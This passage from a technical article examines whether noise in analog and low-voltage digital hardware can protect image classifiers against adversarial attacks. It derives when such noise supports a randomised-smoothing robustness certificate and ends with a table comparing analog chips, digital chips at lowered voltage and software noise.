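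Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a digital memory that gives finer control over the noise. It mixes eight-transistor cells with six-transistor cells, which make errors at low voltage, and the proportion of each sets the error rate for a layer. They tested errors in each layer in turn under FGSM, kept the layers where errors raised adversarial accuracy by more than 5%, and then tested combinations. Errors in stored activations helped more than errors in stored weights, and errors in early layers helped more than errors in late ones.

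For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the chosen design reduced clean accuracy by 2.61 percentage points to 88.78%. The design was selected using the same kind of attack later used to evaluate it, so the benefit may be smaller against other attacks. The mix of cells is also permanent, so the operator can adjust only the voltage.

### What a certificate would need

The proof behind randomised smoothing assumes Gaussian noise in the input, whereas a chip's noise arises inside the network. It can still work if the first layer has suitable noise. Suppose that layer computes

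> y = Wx + n,

where each entry of n is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, whatever the input x. A perturbation δ shifts the centre of y by Wδ. If ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch any vector, the shift is no longer than ‖W‖·‖δ‖. The certified radius is then at least

> R = (σ / (2‖W‖)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B have the same meaning as before. With σ = 0.25 and ‖W‖ = 2, the radius of 0.32 in the earlier example falls to 0.16. The later layers can do anything with y, provided that any noise they add is independent of n.

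Output noise of the kind Lammie and colleagues modelled comes close to this description. Fresh noise in the weights does not, because its size grows with the input, so an attacker can change its spread as well as its centre. Timing faults do not fit either, because a small change to the image can alter which faults occur. Fixed deviations do not fit because they give the same answer on every pass.

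The operator also has to know σ. If σ has fallen by 20% since the last measurement, the calculated radius is 25% too large. A fixed deviation causes no such error, because it is part of the network that the operator tests. However, the test applies only to that chip, and only until its weights drift.

The earlier bound of 93.3% from 100 agreeing passes also assumes that the passes are independent, but analog noise can change slowly. If each group of ten passes shares the same noise, the 100 passes contain only ten independent draws, the bound falls to 50.1%, and the certified radius is almost zero. Ganesan and colleagues found that 128 stored noise vectors were enough to preserve measured robustness, but the proof does not cover them because a fixed set of 128 vectors is not a Gaussian distribution.

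Even with suitable noise, a certificate based on 100 passes takes about 100 times as much computation as a single answer. An analog chip could help by running each pass more efficiently. The operator could then add Gaussian noise of known size to the image in software and treat the chip as part of the classifier when computing the certificate. The chip's own noise would not need a known distribution, but it would have to be independent between passes and keep the same distribution throughout the vote.

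| Property | Analog chip | Digital chip at lowered voltage | Noise from software or a digital generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain against surrogates in the CIFAR-10 comparison | 11.44 points, for 4.10 points of clean accuracy (simulated) | Not in the comparison | 21.28 points, for 12.68 points of clean accuracy |
| Changes from pass to pass | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the program draws new noise |
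| Differs between devices | Programming errors do; wire resistance hardly does | Yes | Only if each device has its own secret number |
| What an attacker with the device can learn | The fixed errors and the distribution of the fresh noise | The usual places and rates of errors | The distribution, and any secret number that leaks |
| Stability over time | Stored weights drift | Varies with temperature | Stable |
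| Extra cost | No extra computation | None for correction; a second pass for detection | 0.26% to 8.05% more area for noise in one layer |
| Control after manufacture | Limited | Voltage, within a narrow range | Full |
| Suitable for a smoothing certificate | Only with fresh, independent noise of known distribution | No | Yes, with Gaussian noise and enough passes |
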